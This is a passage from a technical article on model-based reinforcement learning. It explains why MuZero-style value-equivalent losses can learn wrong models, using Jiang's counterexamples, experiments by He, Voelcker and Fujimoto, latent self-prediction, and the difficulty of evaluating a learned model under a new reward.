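The data come from an agent that acts at random. Suppose its second action in one episode was left. The real reward was 1 if the agent was in A and 0 if it was in C. To calculate the loss, the true model draws its own state, which is also A or C with equal probability. Its predicted reward is correct half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its average squared error is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts a reward of 1/2, so its squared error is always 1/4. The same happens if the second action was right instead of left, and more data don't change either number.

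The policy that goes left in A and right in C always earns 1, and its value under the true model is 1. In the wrong model, the agent is always in B and earns 1/2 whatever it does.

The loss goes wrong because it is computed by replaying the recorded actions regardless of which state the model is in. For any fixed list of actions, the average reward is 1/2, which the wrong model predicts correctly. It fails only for a policy whose actions depend on the state. Predicting the value of the random policy as well wouldn't expose the mistake, because all three states are worth 1/2 under that policy. In Grimm and colleagues' terms, the wrong model is properly value equivalent for the policy that collected the data but not for the better policy.

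Jiang cites later work suggesting that the loss may still be justified in one class of random environments, linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

### An error that the data almost never reveal

In Jiang's second example, the environment is deterministic. Each episode lasts H steps, with only one possible state at each step. Only the last action affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The wrong model records all the actions so far and predicts the correct rewards, except that it predicts 100 for an episode of only right moves. It therefore gives the policy "always go right" a value of 100, when the true value is 0.

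If the data come from random actions, an episode has a 1 in 2ᴴ chance of containing only right moves. For H = 20, that is about one in a million, so 10,000 recorded episodes would have a 1% chance of revealing the error. The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with H, even though no policy visits any state and action more than twice as often as the data do.

Likelihood training would reveal the error much sooner, because after a single right move the wrong model predicts a different next state from the one the agent reaches. The reward loss doesn't measure that difference, so it reveals the error only when the whole sequence occurs.

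A real network is unlikely to predict a reward of 100 that never appears in its data. The example shows that the loss doesn't rule this out, but we need experiments to find out what networks learn.

### Policies unlike the training data

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on cartpole, 30 on a lunar-landing task and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three tasks had deterministic dynamics. To test the model without the critic, they compared the discounted rewards the model predicted over a few steps with those the same actions earned in the real environment.

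They first tested each model on the policy that was collecting its data. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with the horizon. The longest horizons were the same as in training: ten steps for cartpole and lunar landing, and five for Breakout. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for their own agent's policy.

Errors were larger for unfamiliar behaviour. He et al. ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in cartpole, and of four in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences. They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Models were most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In cartpole and lunar landing, early models made large errors on later policies. This is a problem for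 planning because the agent can't find a better policy using a model that doesn't predict it to be better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

The last experiment tested planning directly. MuZero's search normally favours actions to which its learned policy assigns high probability. He and colleagues also ran a free search, which gave every action the same initial weight. In both searches, they replaced the critic with random rollouts in the model, so that a good critic couldn't compensate for errors in the model.

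| Environment | Free search in the learned model | Search guided by the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Worked to some extent, but far worse than with the true dynamics | Better than the policy alone |
| Lunar landing | Failed completely | Better than the policy alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy alone |

Planning improved on the policy much more with the true dynamics, so errors in the learned model were limiting the gains. MuZero's learned policy seems to guide the search away from some of those errors. In cartpole, the model was more accurate on the action sequences that the guided search explored than on those explored without the policy's guidance. But this guidance also keeps the search close to what the agent already does.

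He and colleagues did not run the same tests on a model trained by likelihood or reconstruction. Any model can go wrong on actions that are rare in its data, so these results don't show that predicting only rewards, values and policies makes generalisation worse. He and colleagues suspect that it does when data are scarce, because other losses give the model more to learn from each transition.

### Random outcomes

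In *λ-AC*, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) prove that in stochastic environments the MuZero loss can fail to recover the true model or value function, even with unlimited data and a model class that contains the true model. They then added noise to the actions of a simulated running humanoid. A little noise made no clear difference. At the highest noise level, an agent trained with the MuZero loss did no better than one whose model was trained without a value-aware loss. An agent using IterVAML, which trains the model but not the critic, lost less performance.

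A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, traces the bias to randomness in the model instead of the environment. The bias comes from an extra variance term in the sample-based loss, which favours less varied predictions even when they are wrong. A deterministic model has no such variance, so it avoids the bias. The 2023 paper writes the MuZero loss for a deterministic model, so the newer theory doesn't obviously explain why that agent did so badly on the noisy humanoid.

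The proposed correction draws at least two next states from the model, estimates the extra variance and subtracts it from the loss. Correcting similar problems elsewhere in reinforcement learning requires a second real outcome from the same state, which an agent usually can't get. Here the additional samples come from the model, so they require only more computation.

In Jiang's example, the true model's loss is 1/2, of which 1/4 comes from the model's own variance. Subtracting that variance leaves 1/4, the same as for the wrong model. The correction removes the wrong model's advantage but doesn't identify the true model, since both models predict the same average reward for every sequence of actions.

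Even with the correction, the MuZero loss is unsuitable for training the critic. Suppose the model of the wet ground is perfect, and the robot has an equal chance of ending up safe, with a value of 80, or over the edge, with a value of 0. The loss compares the critic's output at the model's sampled state with the return from a separately sampled real outcome. Whichever state the model samples, the real return is 80 half the time and 0 the other half, so a critic trained only on this loss learns a value of 40 for both states. The average is correct, but the critic no longer distinguishes a safe robot from a fallen one. The paper therefore recommends the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary loss for the critic.

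The researchers measured value errors directly on 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, with a fixed policy, known rewards and models too limited to represent the dynamics fully. The corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value error, lower than with likelihood training or the uncorrected losses, except in nearly deterministic environments. The MuZero-style loss did badly even in those environments, because the models' predictions were highly random at the start of training.

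Across seven tasks with a simulated humanoid or dog, the correction clearly helped the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. Models that predict a distribution did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator has no randomness. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model with IterVAML did best. These results measure the agent's return, which depends on much more than the accuracy of the model's values.

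The same paper proves that, if the functions involved are continuous, a deterministic latent model can give the exact expected value of the next state in a random environment. This helps explain why deterministic models often work, but the result covers only one value function and one step. Jiang's wrong model also gives the correct expected value under the random policy, since B is worth as much as the average of A and C, but it can give the wrong value when the policy changes.

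### Giving the latent state a target

Many newer agents compromise by adding latent self-prediction. The model predicts the next latent state, and the loss compares this with the encoder's output for the real next observation:

‖predicted latent state − encoding of the actual next observation‖²

Self-prediction trains the transition to predict the encoding of the next observation, so the model doesn't have to reproduce every pixel. Training treats that target encoding as fixed, which makes it harder for the model to reduce its loss by encoding every observation the same way. TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control that plans with its model, combines self-prediction with reward and value prediction.

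λ-AC is a framework that Voelcker and colleagues built to compare such combinations. On a walking robot that had to run, every loss worked much better with a latent state than with direct predictions of the robot's physical state. IterVAML diverged without self-prediction but worked with it, so its earlier failures were at least partly due to how researchers had implemented it. The MuZero loss could manage without self-prediction, possibly because its value targets include real rewards.

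They also tested whether value-aware losses add anything to self-prediction. With standard networks, both the MuZero loss and IterVAML helped on the humanoid, the hardest of three robots, but made little difference on the other two. With smaller networks, the MuZero loss clearly helped on the two easier robots, while the lack of capacity hurt IterVAML more. No small model did better than random behaviour on the humanoid. This fits the idea that value-aware training matters most when the model can't represent everything, though the model still needs some capacity.

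Good returns from such agents don't prove that their rollouts are accurate. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) trained an agent, MR.Q, to predict rewards, next latent states and episode endings, but used these predictions only to learn an encoding. MR.Q never plans or trains on simulated trajectories. On 28 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, it had a higher average return than TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, whether the input was physical states or images. DreamerV3 did better on Atari, with 40 times as many parameters.

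When Fujimoto et al. removed the prediction losses, MR.Q's average return on the control tasks fell by about 190 points out of 1,000 with physical states and 70 with images. Learning to predict therefore helped, even though the agent never used its predictions to simulate anything. Fujimoto et al. argue that the encoding may be the most valuable part of model-based learning, even for agents that do plan. He et al. tentatively reach a similar conclusion about MuZero.

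Self-prediction also brings back the problem with expectation models. A deterministic model trained this way learns the average of the possible next encodings, which gives the right value only if value is linear in the encoding. Otherwise, different predictions minimize the two parts of the loss. On the wet ground, the value term is lowest for a latent state with a value of 40, while the self-prediction term is lowest for the average of the "safe" and "fallen" encodings, to which the critic might assign almost any value.

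### New rewards

Changing the reward changes which models are value equivalent, so a model trained on one reward may be wrong for another. A larger network doesn't solve this, because the model can reach zero loss while mispredicting everything irrelevant to the original reward. The experiments above keep each task's reward fixed, so they don't show how much accuracy such a model would lose under a new reward.

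Even applying a new reward can be difficult. For example, a delivery robot may earn a reward for each parcel, and an evaluator may later want to know how often it passes within 10 cm of a person. If the model predicts positions, the evaluator can measure the distance at every simulated step. A MuZero-style latent state has no labelled positions, so the evaluator would have to train a new predictor on recordings of near misses. That works only if the encoder kept information about where people are. Self-prediction doesn't guarantee this, because it tests the model only on what the encoder kept.
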